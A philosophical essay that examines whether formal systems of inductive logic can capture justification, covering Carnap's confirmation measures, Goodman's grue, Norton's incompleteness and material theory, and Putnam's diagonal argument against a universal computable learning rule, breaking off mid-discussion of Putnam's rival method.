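# Can Formal Systems of Inductive Logic Capture Justification?

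## What would it take for a formal system to capture justification?

Inductive logic is the study of exact rules for how strongly evidence supports a conclusion it does not guarantee. Rudolf Carnap, a German-born philosopher, worked on its most ambitious version from 1942 until his death in 1970. He wanted its rules to be as explicit as those of deductive logic. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in two quite different ways that no such rules could fully succeed. His first argument is a 1963 mathematical proof about what one can learn by following computable rules. His second, made later, uses a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel about what a formal theory can prove about itself.

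Both arguments concern justification. A belief is justified when the available evidence and reasons make it reasonable to hold. Justification neither guarantees truth nor follows from it. A commuter who reads in the current timetable that a train leaves at 8:10 has good reason to believe it. If a signal fails and the train never runs, her belief was false but still reasonable. Her neighbour, who settles on 8:10 because ten is his lucky number, may turn out to be right but has no justification. Carnap applies this distinction to inductive rules in *On Inductive Logic* (1945), where he holds that a false prediction does not show that the procedure behind it was incorrect.

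Justification is also different from proof. Almost nothing that people reasonably believe about trains, medicines or tomorrow's weather has a proof. And if someone believes a theorem because of a coin toss, without having seen its proof, the existence of that proof does not justify his belief.

Philosophers disagree about how much a believer must understand about what justifies her belief. Sprenger's *Confirmation and Induction* mentions reliabilism as one way to weaken scepticism about induction. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually leads to true conclusions, even when nobody can explain why the process works. Inductive logic instead starts with the evidence and what it supports.

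### Entailment and partial support

In a valid deductive argument, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. If every coin in a box is silver and this coin is from the box, then this coin is silver, and no further information can make the inference invalid. Suppose instead we know only that ten coins drawn from the box were all silver. That supports the prediction that the next coin will be silver, but the prediction may be false. The support also comes in degrees (a thousand silver coins would give more), and new information can weaken it. If we learn that a child dropped a handful of copper coins into the box, the ten observations support the prediction less, even though they are still true.

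In his 1921 *Treatise on Probability*, John Maynard Keynes treated this weaker tie as a logical relation in its own right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* quotes his definition, which says that a probability relation of degree α holds between premises and conclusion if knowing the premises justifies a rational belief of degree α in the conclusion. Carnap also took probability to measure justification, and in 1963 he described his own version as the degree to which a person is rationally entitled to believe a hypothesis on the evidence.

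Carnap wrote the degree of confirmation of hypothesis h on evidence e as c(h,e). It is 1 when e entails h, 0 when e rules h out, and between the two for most pairs of sentences. He distinguished it from the other thing people call probability, the long-run frequency of a property. A frequency is a fact about the world that has to be found by counting. But once the rules are in place, a statement such as "c(h,e) = 3/4" is true or false by logic alone, just as "e entails h" is. Because facts enter only through e, Carnap required anyone who applies the logic to include all the relevant evidence in e.

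### Weighing possible worlds

To show where the numbers come from, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* uses a small world with four individuals and a single property. The individuals could be four balls, a, b, c and d, each either blue or not. A complete description of this world specifies whether each ball is blue, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 complete descriptions, which Carnap called state-descriptions.

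The first step is to give each description a positive weight, with the sixteen weights adding up to 1. These weights are the prior, the probabilities that a reasoner assigns before any evidence is in. The weight m of any other sentence is the sum of the weights of the descriptions in which that sentence is true. Then

c(h,e) = m(e and h) / m(e).

The degree to which evidence e confirms hypothesis h is the share of the total weight of the possible worlds fitting e that belongs to worlds where h is also true. If that share is 100%, e entails h. In this sense, Carnap thought of confirmation as partial entailment.

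The degree of confirmation now depends on how the descriptions are weighted. A reasoner who makes the obvious choice, 1/16 for each, cannot learn from experience. Suppose a, b and c have all turned out blue. Two descriptions remain, one with d blue and one without. They have equal weight, so the degree of confirmation that d is blue is 1/2, the same as before anyone looked. Carnap made the point with a larger world, in which a person examines a hundred individuals and asks whether number 101 has a certain property. Under equal weights, the answer is 1/2 whether all hundred had the property, or fifty, or none.

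Carnap's alternative first requires symmetry. The balls differ only in name, so swapping their names should make no difference, and descriptions with the same number of blue balls must get equal weight. This sorts the sixteen descriptions into five groups. Carnap then gives each group the same total weight, 1/5, and divides it equally among the descriptions in that group.

| Number of blue balls | Descriptions in the group | Weight of each, if all sixteen are equal | Weight of each, on Carnap's measure |
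|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | 1/30 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

If a, b and c are blue, the degree of confirmation that d is blue is now 1/5 divided by (1/5 + 1/20), which is 4/5. It is 2/3 after one blue ball and 3/4 after two, so learning is now possible, because each blue ball raises the degree of confirmation that the next will be blue.

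This has a drawback, which is visible in the weights Carnap assigned in the table. Before anyone has looked at a ball, the world in which all four are blue has six times the weight of any particular world with two blue and two not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a bias towards the uniformity of the world. The bias is an inductive assumption, meaning an assumption about the world that is built into a prior and on which the prior's success depends. Carnap thought the reasons for symmetry were compelling, but he was more guarded about treating the five groups equally. He conceded that no immediately recognizable feature of the definition could justify equal treatment, and that only its consequences could.

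### The rule for the next observation

For larger samples nobody has to list descriptions, because the sums collapse into a short formula. Carnap generalized his measure in 1952 into a whole family of rules, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* gives the version he reached by 1963. Suppose that every observation falls into exactly one of several kinds (red, green, blue, say). The degree of confirmation that the next one will be of kind i is

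(n_i + λ/k) / (n + λ).

Here n is the number of observations so far, n_i is how many of them were of kind i, and k is the number of kinds. λ (lambda) is a number, zero or greater, that sets how slowly the reasoner moves away from the starting value of 1/k. It acts like λ imaginary observations, spread evenly over the kinds, made before the real ones begin.

Suppose a trial has two outcomes, success and failure, so that k = 2, and let λ = 2. After 8 successes in 10 trials, the degree of confirmation that the next trial succeeds is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75. This lies between the observed frequency of 0.8 and the starting value of 0.5 because the formula is a weighted average of the two, with weight n/(n + λ) on the observed frequency and the rest on the starting value. For two outcomes, λ = 2 gives the measure in the table above, so three blue balls out of three again yield (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) =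 4/5.

| λ | After 8 successes in 10 | After 800 successes in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.799 |
| 10 | 0.650 | 0.797 |
| 100 | 0.527 | 0.773 |
| infinite | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Both ends of the range are unattractive. At λ = 0 the rule repeats the observed frequency, so three successes in three trials make the fourth certain, which Carnap found hardly acceptable. At infinite λ we again have a reasoner who never learns. Logic does not pick one rule from the continuum in between. In 1952 this did not trouble Carnap, who compared an inductive method to a saw or a car that its owner may exchange for a better one after some use. He later preferred to settle the choice on theoretical grounds. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach objected that the adjustable number undermines the idea of a *logic* of induction, because if experience decides which λ is adequate, the standard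 for that decision needs its own justification. The table supports their objection for small samples, where the same ten trials can give anything from 0.5 to 0.8, depending on λ. The choice matters much less for large samples, since every finite λ eventually leads towards the observed frequency, but that doesn't help someone who has to decide after ten observations.

Carnap's measure also has an awkward result about laws. In a world of a million balls of which the first thousand have all been blue, the degree of confirmation that the next ball is blue is 1,001/1,002. The degree of confirmation that *all* the balls are blue is about one in a thousand, and in an infinite world it is exactly zero, however many blue balls anyone observes. Carnap accepted this. He argued that an engineer who calls a law of mechanics very reliable is betting only that it will hold for this bridge, not throughout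 all of space and time, and the measure can give that claim a high degree of confirmation. Others were less satisfied, and in 1966 Jaakko Hintikka published a modified system in which laws can receive positive support.

### Algorithms and their limits

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a person or a machine can carry out without judgement or luck. A quantity is computable if some algorithm always halts with the answer or, where the answer has endless decimals, with as many correct decimals as anyone requests. The number π, for example, is computable. For a rule such as c(h,e) to be computable, a single algorithm must do this for every h and e in the language. A computable rule can still be impractical. With three individuals and seven properties there are more than two million state-descriptions, and Carnap noted that a perfectly definite procedure can take too long for anyone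 to complete.

Some quantities cannot be computed even with unlimited time. The standard example is whether a computer program halts or runs for ever. Suppose an algorithm H could take the text of any program and correctly output whether it halts. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text and does the opposite, looping for ever if H outputs "halts" and stopping if H outputs "runs for ever". H would then be wrong about D, so H cannot exist. Alan Turing proved this in 1936. This reasoning is a diagonal argument, a proof that uses a rule's own outputs to construct a case on which the rule fails.

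Some quantities cannot be computed, but an algorithm can still approach them from below. Suppose we number all programs, give the first a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and consider the total weight of those that halt. An algorithm can run all the programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and add each program's weight when that program halts. The running total only rises, and it approaches the true value. But no algorithm can work out how much is still missing, because none can tell in general whether a program that is still running will ever halt. A quantity is called lower semi-computable if an algorithm can approach it from below, even if no algorithm can bound the remaining error.

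Limit computability is a still weaker condition. An algorithm's successive guesses approach the quantity, but there is no way to tell when they are close. One example is the total weight of the even-numbered halting programs minus the total weight of the odd-numbered ones. The running difference converges to the right value, but it can rise and fall along the way, so the current guess is not even a lower bound.

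The last tool is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference so explicit that an algorithm can check any proof in it, and it is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction. Gödel showed that such a theory, if it contains a modest amount of arithmetic, can express the claim "this theory is consistent" by coding its own formulas as numbers. He also showed that if the theory is consistent, it does not prove that claim. This is not a reason to doubt the theory. A stronger theory may well prove it consistent, but the stronger theory, if consistent, does not prove its own consistency.

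### Three demands

The question whether a formal system can "capture" justification runs together three demands, which a system might meet or fail separately.

**Correctness** requires the rules to give the right verdict in every case. Carnap's working test was agreement with careful scientific judgement wherever that judgement is definite. Giving all state-descriptions equal weight fails this test immediately, but his own measure passes some nontrivial tests. Ernest Nagel had doubted that any single number could reflect the value of varied evidence, and Carnap computed the cases Nagel had described. On plausible assumptions, 100 favourable instances split evenly between two kinds of specimen confirmed a law more than four times as strongly as 200 instances split 198 to 2. The challenge to correctness comes from Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue", which yields opposite predictions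 from the same observations if the rules depend only on the form of sentences.

**Computability** is the demand that an algorithm can apply the rules. Carnap's measure meets it in the simple languages he mostly studied, which have properties but no relations, even for sentences about infinitely many individuals. In richer languages, the difficulty is with computability alone. Putnam's 1963 proof instead shows that the first two demands conflict, because no computable rule learns every computable pattern. A defender of formal rules can still ask for less than full computability, or for less than success on every pattern.

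**Self-justification** is the demand that people can be justified in accepting the rules themselves. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that no deductive argument leads from past observations to the future, and that an inductive argument for induction assumes what it is supposed to establish. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap's mature answer was that the reasons for the axioms of inductive logic rest on intuitive judgements about which inductive inferences are valid. This may be enough for a logic that covers only part of human reasoning, because the intuitions can remain outside the system. But a theory of *all* human justification would also have to cover our justification for accepting the theory itself. Putnam used a Gödelian argument to conclude that we could not be justified in accepting such a theory if it were formal. If he was right, the rules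 might be correct in every case, and a machine might already be running them, but no one could reasonably believe that these were the rules.

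## Can support be read off the form of the evidence?

Using Carnap's measure means counting blue balls, which presupposes that "blue" is a suitable word to count with. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman began questioning this in 1946. His best-known version of the objection, from 1954, uses two descriptions of the same emeralds.

### Green and grue

Let t be a future moment, say midnight at the end of this year. An emerald is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. A grue emerald dug up after t was blue all along, so no emerald has to change colour to be grue.

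Every emerald examined so far was green. Each was also grue, because it was examined before t. These two reports have the same form, "All examined emeralds were F," but the first supports the prediction that an emerald first examined after t will be green, and the second supports the prediction that it will be grue, and therefore blue.

Carnap's measure gives both predictions the same value. Suppose there are four emeralds, each green or blue. Someone examines a, b and c before t and finds them green, but does not examine d until after t. The counterpart of *grue* is *bleen*, which applies to an emerald if it is examined before t and blue, or not examined before t and green. Two possible worlds fit the evidence, and their weights depend on whether we describe them using *green* and *blue* or *grue* and *bleen*.

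| World | In green and blue | Weight, counting green | In grue and bleen | Weight, counting grue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d is green | four green | 1/5 | three grue, one bleen | 1/20 |
| d is blue | three green, one blue | 1/20 | four grue | 1/5 |

The degree of confirmation that d is green is 4/5 if we count green, but if we count grue, the degree of confirmation that d is *blue* is 4/5. More evidence makes the clash worse. After a hundred green emeralds, Carnap's formula with λ = 2 gives 101/102 to "the next is green" in one language and 101/102 to "the next is grue" in the other. Changing λ changes both numbers equally. Neither language contradicts itself, since a reasoner who counts green gives "the next is grue" only 1/102, but the formula doesn't determine which language to use.

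Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition includes a date, since which predicates need a date depends on which ones we start with. If we start with "grue" and "bleen", we need a date to define "green": an emerald is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is bleen.

Many ordinary properties are also ones that nobody would project from a sample to the next case. Groves (2015), in *Let's Reappraise Carnapian Inductive Logic!*, a doctoral thesis that defends Carnap, gives the example of a tube of fourteen or fifteen fruit pastilles. The manufacturer tries to mix the flavours, so a blackcurrant pastille at the top makes further blackcurrants less likely. Even green can't always be projected. In a deck with a fixed number of green cards, each green card drawn lowers the chance of another.

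### Carnap's replies

Carnap first replied in 1947. He wrote that the people who had formulated inductive rules had tacitly meant them only for purely qualitative properties, and that a complete formulation should include that restriction. In his last work on the subject, he considered a language rich enough to define grue. In that language, an axiom that holds for blue and green would need a condition to keep it from applying to grue. Any argument that the condition does this belongs to what he called applied inductive logic, where the predicates already have meanings.

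Carnap's collaborator Richard Jeffrey concluded more generally in 1966 that two languages can have exactly the same syntax and still need different confirmation functions, so whoever chooses the function has to consider what the words mean. Support therefore cannot be read off the form of the evidence alone. Groves argues that this does little to weaken Carnap's position, because Carnap never limited himself to axioms that work under every interpretation.

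A formal system can certainly state which predicates project. Groves does it with a language that has one predicate G for green and another, G′, for grue. A rule fixes how they are related: for emeralds numbered before t, G′ applies exactly when G does, and from t onwards exactly when G does not. Then comes an axiom for G alone. For any evidence e about earlier emeralds,

m(the one after next is G | e, and the next is G) > m(the one after next is G | e).

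An axiom requires each further green emerald to raise the probability of another. There is no such axiom for G′. For the pastilles, the inequality would be reversed, so that each further one lowered the probability of another.

However, stating the assumption does not justify it. Someone who prefers grue can write an equally precise axiom by replacing G with G′. Groves accepts this. He says the formalization leaves Hume's problem unsolved, but that no other research programme has solved it either, and that Carnap never set out to solve it.

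The Hungarian philosopher Imre Lakatos had been much harsher about the same limitation. In 1968 he wrote that Carnap had promised an "inductive judge" and was ending up with a calculus of beliefs "on whose rationality he cannot pronounce". Groves thinks Lakatos got the history wrong, and quotes a 1953 passage in which Carnap compares his work with that of Aristotle, who had made explicit a kind of reasoning that people already used. But their dispute is about what Carnap intended, and on either account Carnap's system does not show that we are justified in projecting green.

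Carnap's late appeal to inductive intuition does not seem to fill the gap, even though almost everyone finds the grue prediction absurd. On Groves's reading, Carnap meant inductive logic to codify the intuitions people have, and did not think those intuitions revealed true axioms. People who had grown up counting grue things would presumably have different intuitions, which would be no harder to codify. If our intuitions are better than theirs, the reason has to come from outside the system.

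### Norton's incompleteness proof

Goodman's argument depends on one odd word. John Norton, a philosopher of science, argues that every formal system needs outside help to keep such words from causing trouble. In *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference*, Norton (2019) calls a calculus complete if it captures all the facts about inductive support in some domain using only the resources of that domain. He then proves that a complete calculus is trivial, given three conditions. The proof relies on symmetry, not on computability or self-reference.

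**Deductive definability** is Norton's formal version of completeness. It requires the strength of B's support for A to depend only on which propositions entail which. It excludes judgements about what is simple, natural or likely unless the calculus can derive them from those entailments.

**Asymptotic stability** allows strengths of support to shift as we split the possibilities more finely, but requires them to approach the same fixed limit however we split them. For example, we can split "the die shows one" into "the die shows one and lands on the left of the table" and "the die shows one and lands on the right".

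**Continuity** says, roughly, that once there are very many possibilities, adding or removing a few of one kind makes almost no difference.

Norton allows the strengths to shift at first because splitting possibilities is sometimes useful. Suppose a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a square board. The probability that it lands inside the largest circle that fits on the board is π/4, about 0.785. With ten equally likely possibilities, the closest we can get is 0.8, and with a hundred it is 0.79. For the die, the side of the table is irrelevant, but a rule that only counts possibilities still raises the probability of "one" from 1/6 to 2/7 after the split, because "one" now covers two of seven cases.

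The proof relies mainly on a symmetry between atoms, Norton's name for the finest possibilities. If we swap the names of two atoms, every entailment has an exact counterpart, so in a deductively definable calculus, strengths of support can depend only on *how many* atoms fall under each combination of propositions. Suppose two atoms, a₁ and a₂, have equal support. If we split a₁ into 99 parts, it contains 99 of the 100 atoms, and a calculus that depends on the count will now give a₁ more support. If we split a₂ instead, the same calculus will give a₂ more support. The strengths can settle on one limit under both kinds of splitting only if the calculus treats 99 atoms out of 100 and 1 out of 100 alike.

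The full proof extends this to any fixed, finite set of propositions. If two pairs have the same pattern of entailments, suitable splitting can give them the same numbers of atoms, so their strengths must share a limit. Continuity then connects one pattern to the next, so all the strengths converge to the same value, and a contradiction ends up with as much support as a certainty.

This result explains what Carnap's measure requires but does not refute it. As with the blue balls, giving all sixteen descriptions equal weight rules out learning, so Carnap gave equal weight to *groups* of descriptions instead. How the descriptions are grouped depends on whether we count green or grue, and entailment does not settle which to count. Norton calls anything of this kind external inductive content. His own examples include a preferred way of dividing up the possibilities and Solomonoff's prior, which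 favours hypotheses with short programs.

Subjective Bayesians, who treat the prior as a matter of personal opinion, hope that enough evidence will wash the opinion out. Norton replies with the rule for comparing two hypotheses:

P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = [P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)].

Suppose the evidence favours H₁ by a thousand to one. Someone whose prior favoured H₂ by a million to one will still favour H₂ by a thousand to one. However much evidence has come in so far, some prior would still leave H₂ favoured. We can rule out such priors as unreasonable, but we need a reason for doing so, and that reason is again external content.

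The weakest premise is probably stability. A defender of formal rules could say that support is always relative to some way of dividing up the possibilities, and that nobody should expect it to survive every splitting. This seems a fair objection to the triviality result, but it doesn't restore completeness, because someone still has to choose the division. Norton also shows that using the same calculus to justify the external content doesn't help, because the theorem applies once we merge that calculation with the original one.

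### Facts in place of schemas

Norton thinks the missing content consists of facts about the subject being studied. His earlier paper, *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), compares two inferences. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. The two inferences have the same form, but chemists routinely rely on inferences like the first and would be foolish to rely on the second.

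The difference is that bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton's *material theory*, whose slogan is "All induction is local," holds that inductions are licensed by facts like these and not by any universal schema.

The word "generally" matters here because some elements, such as sulphur, come in different forms with different melting points. A chemist who generalizes about bismuth takes the risk that bismuth does too, so the inference is still inductive even when we add the fact about elements to the premises.

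Norton argues that a schema for inductive inference cannot be both universal and useful. If we allow "some A's are B's, so all A's are B's" only where the A's are uniform, we have to say what "uniform" means. If it means "such that the schema works", the rule is circular, and if we define it in terms of chemical elements, the rule is no longer universal. The philosopher W. V. Quine proposed that "green" is a natural kind term and "grue" is not. Norton answers that we have no universal account of natural kinds either, and that scientists identify them using their current theories.

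In practice, the material theory is quite close to Groves's restricted axiom, since both add a substantive assumption for the case at hand. But Norton's assumption is a claim about the world that investigators can test. For emeralds, it would be a fact about what gives them their colour, which seems a much better reason for projecting green than a stipulation.

According to Norton, the licensing fact justifies an induction whether or not the scientist is aware of it. Imagine two apprentices who have never heard of elements. One generalizes from three samples of bismuth and the other from three samples of wax. The first apprentice's inference is much more reliable, which may be enough for a reliabilist. But if justification depends on the evidence and reasons available to a person, the two seem equally justified. To be better justified, the first apprentice needs some reason to believe that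 samples of an element are alike, and that is itself the conclusion of an induction.

### The charge of regress

Norton (2013) accepts in *A Material Dissolution of the Problem of Induction* that this starts a regress, but argues that it is much less harmful than the one universal rules face. If we justify the rule "expect observed patterns to continue" by its past success, we are using the rule to justify itself. We could instead say that the best explanation of the rule's success is that it is a good rule, and then defend inference to the best explanation by the severe tests it has passed, but we soon run out of rules to appeal to. Norton adds in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* that the same problem arises for rules of probability.

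When facts justify an inductive inference, each step in tracing that justification leads to more of science. We believe that samples of an element are alike because they consist of atoms of the same type, arranged in the same way. That belief rests on a long series of investigations in chemistry and physics, which relied on further facts.

Several philosophers doubt that this helps. Elliott Sober, who holds a similar view of induction, argued in 1988 that when an observation and a hypothesis are not deductively related, the observation supports the hypothesis only relative to a background theory. On his view, some background theory is needed however far back we trace the justification, and present observations alone never justify a prediction. Norton had suggested that some chains of justification may end in brute facts of experience that need no further justification. Samir Okasha replied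 in 2005 that, if so, it is hard to see why every induction should need a licensing fact. John Worrall and Thomas Kelly have also pressed versions of the regress objection. The common worry is that the earliest facts are too meagre to support inductions of any real scope.

Norton replies that his critics picture knowledge in layers, each resting only on those below. In mature science, he says, support runs in many directions, as it does among the stones of an arch. Scientists can adopt a hypothesis provisionally, use it to license inductions and find support for it later. Norton also argues that even if the material theory does not stop the regress, it is no worse off than any other account of induction.

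The arch analogy explains how facts that scientists already accept can support one another, but it is less clear that it answers Goodman. We could rewrite chemistry and physics in grue-like terms, so that the new theories agree with ours about everything before t and diverge afterwards. These new theories would support one another just as strongly as ours do. So mutual support cannot be the whole reason for preferring our theories, and Norton's fallback would leave the material theory with the same unsolved problem as Carnap's.

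### Putnam on background knowledge

Putnam discussed many of the same difficulties in *Much Ado About Not Very Much*, published in a 1988 issue of the journal *Daedalus* on artificial intelligence. He asks why there are satisfactory formal rules for deduction and none for induction. A compact set of rules for induction, if there were one, could form part of what he calls a "Master Program" for intelligence. His doubts are about similarity, conflicting inductions and background knowledge.

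To make an induction about knives, we must first be able to tell which things are knives. Knives don't all look alike, but people make them all to cut or stab, so a system that groups them correctly has to understand purposes. A Chihuahua and a Great Dane look like different species, but we count them as one because they can produce fertile offspring. We can apply a rule that starts from a list of A's and B's only after we have done this kind of classification.

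Inductions can also conflict. Putnam borrows an example from Goodman in which, as far as anyone knows, nobody who has entered Emerson Hall at Harvard could speak Inuit. Projecting this regularity would lead us to predict that Ukuk, an Inuit speaker who lives in Alaska, will lose the language when he walks in. Goodman rejected the prediction because it conflicts with a better entrenched law, that people do not lose a language by entering a new place. Putnam takes entrenchment to depend on the number and variety of confirming instances, and he doubts that this is how we know to reject the prediction. As a child he had no idea how often either regularity had been confirmed, but he would still have known that the prediction was silly. He suggests that belief in the law may be partly innate.

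In ordinary cases, our willingness to draw an inference depends largely on background knowledge. We readily draw conclusions about uranium atoms in the near future from a sample of uranium atoms, but we are much less willing to draw conclusions about the customs of later generations from a sample of people. Like Norton's bismuth and wax, the two inferences have the same form. But Putnam does not think background knowledge can be the whole answer. Sometimes we have very little of it, and sometimes a new theory conflicts with it and we have to decide which to give up. He found that nobody had much to say about those cases beyond vague talk of simplicity.

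Putnam saw two ways to give a machine the background knowledge it would need. Researchers could write it all in, which would take generations and would probably produce a machine unable to question what it had been told. Or the machine could learn from people, as a child does, but it would first have to understand natural language, which raised the same problems again. Putnam did not claim to have proved the task impossible. He allowed that a general learning method of manageable size might exist, but said he knew of nobody with an interesting idea about how it would work.

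As a judgement about practice, this is out of date. Large language models have since acquired a great deal of background knowledge from general training methods applied to enormous amounts of text. But this does not show that form alone is enough, because people wrote most of that text, and it already reflects which things they consider similar and which patterns they expect to continue.

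## Can one computable rule learn every computable pattern?

Putnam's 1988 doubts were judgements about what researchers were likely to achieve, so better machines could prove them wrong. Twenty-five years earlier, he had offered a proof in *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic* (1979), which first appeared in 1963 in the Library of Living Philosophers' *Rudolf Carnap*, along with Carnap's replies to his critics. Putnam agreed that philosophers should keep looking for more precise statements of the inductive techniques used in science, but thought it misguided to try to define a numerical degree of confirmation. He admitted that intuition and plausible argument could not justify asking Carnap to give up the attempt, so he tried to show that no definition could do as well as a reasonably good inductive judge does without one.

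In a radio talk from the same period, Putnam described a system of inductive logic as the design for a learning machine. He said that if there were one correct degree of confirmation, a machine that followed it would be the cleverest possible learner. His proof is meant to show that no such machine can exist.

### Two conditions

Suppose observations come in a fixed order, and each has one of two outcomes, 1 or 0. A pattern is an endless sequence of these outcomes, and it is computable if some algorithm can work out the outcome at any position. "All 1s" and strict alternation are both computable. Putnam's example is a sequence in which the prime-numbered positions, and only those, are red. No algorithm can produce some sequences, but Putnam does not ask anyone to learn those.

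Putnam's first condition is that the rule eventually detects every computable pattern. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, states this as a requirement that the probability the rule gives the next outcome must rise above 1/2 after enough observations and stay there. This is a modest standard, since a rule could meet it without ever being more than 51% confident. Putnam imposed it because he thought our actual inductive methods would find any computable pattern sooner or later, so a formal reconstruction should too.

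The second condition is that the rule is computable. Without some such requirement, the rule would not be an explicit method that a person or machine could follow.

### The proof

For any computable rule, we can construct a sequence one outcome at a time. We first compute the probability that the rule gives to a 1 at the first position. If it is more than 1/2, we make the first outcome 0, and otherwise we make it 1. We then treat that outcome as evidence, compute the probability of a 1 at the second position, choose the second outcome in the same way, and continue like this forever. Because the probabilities of 1 and 0 add up to 1, the outcome we choose always has a probability of 1/2 or less.

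If the rule is computable, the resulting sequence is too, because the instructions in the last paragraph are then an algorithm. But the rule never gives the actual next outcome a probability above 1/2, however long the sequence runs, so it fails to detect a computable pattern. The same argument works for any computable rule, so no rule meets both conditions.

This is a diagonal argument, like the one about halting programs. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) gives the short version and describes Putnam's original as "somewhat involved" and based on Gödel's. The original also assumes less. Putnam required only that, for any computable pattern and any starting point, we can compute a number of further instances that would be enough to bring the probability of the next one above 1/2. He did not require an algorithm for the probabilities themselves.

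We can prove the result from this weaker condition by building the sequence in blocks. We start with a run of 1s, compute how long it has to be before the rule gives another 1 a probability above 1/2, and put a 0 at that point. We then do the same with a new run of 1s, and repeat this forever. The rule gives each of the infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2, so its probability for the actual next digit never stays above 1/2.

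Building in blocks also repairs a small gap in the short proof. When a probability has endless decimals, an algorithm that calculates it more and more precisely may never settle whether it is exactly 1/2 or very slightly more. If it really is more, though, a precise enough calculation will eventually show this, and the blocks need nothing else. (If no run of 1s is ever long enough, the rule has already failed to detect "all 1s".)

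### Laws with probability zero

Putnam could have required the rule to eventually give a high probability to the pattern as a whole, which sounds more natural. But Carnap's measure fails that test even for "all 1s", just as it did for "all the balls are blue", for a reason unrelated to computability.

Carnap's rule with λ = 2 gives the first 1 a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3, the third 3/4 and so on. The probability that the first N outcomes are all 1 is therefore

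1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × N/(N + 1) = 1/(N + 1),

because everything else cancels. The more individuals a law covers, the smaller this becomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap required the probability of a law about infinitely many individuals to be the limit of its probabilities in larger and larger finite worlds, and here that limit is zero. No observation can raise it afterwards, because if h has no weight to begin with, "h and e" has none either.

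Karl Popper often raised this objection against Carnap, who replied, as with the engineer's bridge, that what matters is how well the evidence supports the law's next instance. Putnam framed his condition in terms of the next instance, so he judged Carnap's systems by a standard that Carnap accepted. Carnap's systems can also meet Putnam's condition for the pattern "all 1s", since the probability they give to another 1 approaches certainty.

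*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) restates Putnam's result as the claim that every computable probability measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence. This follows from the construction, since each outcome gets at most 1/2 and the first n outcomes together get at most (1/2)ⁿ. This claim alone would not have troubled Carnap much, because his λ = 2 measure gives *every* infinite sequence probability zero, including those it learns.

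However, a rule is guaranteed to learn any sequence to which it gives a positive probability. Suppose it gives an entire sequence a probability of 1/1,000 at the start. If that sequence is the true one, the rule can assign a probability of 1/2 or less to the actual next outcome at most nine times. Ten such assignments would bring the probability of the whole sequence down to 1/1,024 or less. Hintikka's modification therefore solves a real problem by giving some laws a positive probability. But no computable prior can give every computable pattern a positive probability.

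### A rule that cannot learn to alternate

We can apply the construction to the rule (n₁ + 1)/(n + 2), where n₁ is the number of 1s among the n outcomes so far. If we choose 1 at ties, the pattern that defeats this rule is very simple.

| Position | 1s so far | Probability of a 1 | Outcome we choose | Probability the rule gave it | All outcomes so far, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
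| 2 | 1 of 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 | 1/30 |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/60 |
| 6 | 3 of 5 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 | 1/140 |

The sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on for ever. A child would see the pattern within a dozen outcomes. The rule gives the first four outcomes together a probability of 1/30, which is worse than the 1/16 they would get from treating each outcome as a fair coin toss. Even after 1,001 outcomes, it gives the next one, a 0, a probability of 501/1,003, slightly below 1/2. A gambler who bets at even odds on whichever outcome the rule favours, and doesn't bet when it favours neither, will bet on 1 at every even-numbered position and lose every time.

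Any finite value of λ above zero produces the same sequence. The rule fails because it counts the 1s without regard to their order.

We can improve it by keeping separate counts of what has followed a 1 and what has followed a 0, and applying Carnap's formula to each. After ten alternating outcomes, a 0 has been followed by a 1 four times and never by another 0, so the improved rule has learned the pattern and gives the next 1 a probability of (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 5/6. But if we run Putnam's construction on the improved rule, again choosing 1 at ties, we get 1, 1, 0 and then 1, 1, 0, 0 repeated forever. A rule that looks back two places would learn that sequence, but the construction would then produce another that it could not learn. We can keep repairing the rule in this way, but we will never reach a computable rule that needs no further repair.

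### Putnam's rival method

If no method could meet both conditions, it would be unfair to fault Carnap's for failing. Putnam therefore described a method that he thought could meet them without using degrees of confirmation.

The method works from a list of hypotheses, in the order people propose them. It accepts the earliest one that agrees with all the observations so far and uses it to predict until an observation refutes it. Suppose the true pattern has a 1 at every prime-numbered position and a 0 everywhere else. Someone first proposes "always 0", which fails at position 2. The next proposal is "1 at position 2 and at every odd position after that". This works for positions 3 to 8 but fails at 9, which is odd and not prime. If "1 at the primes" comes next, the method accepts it and makes no more mistakes.

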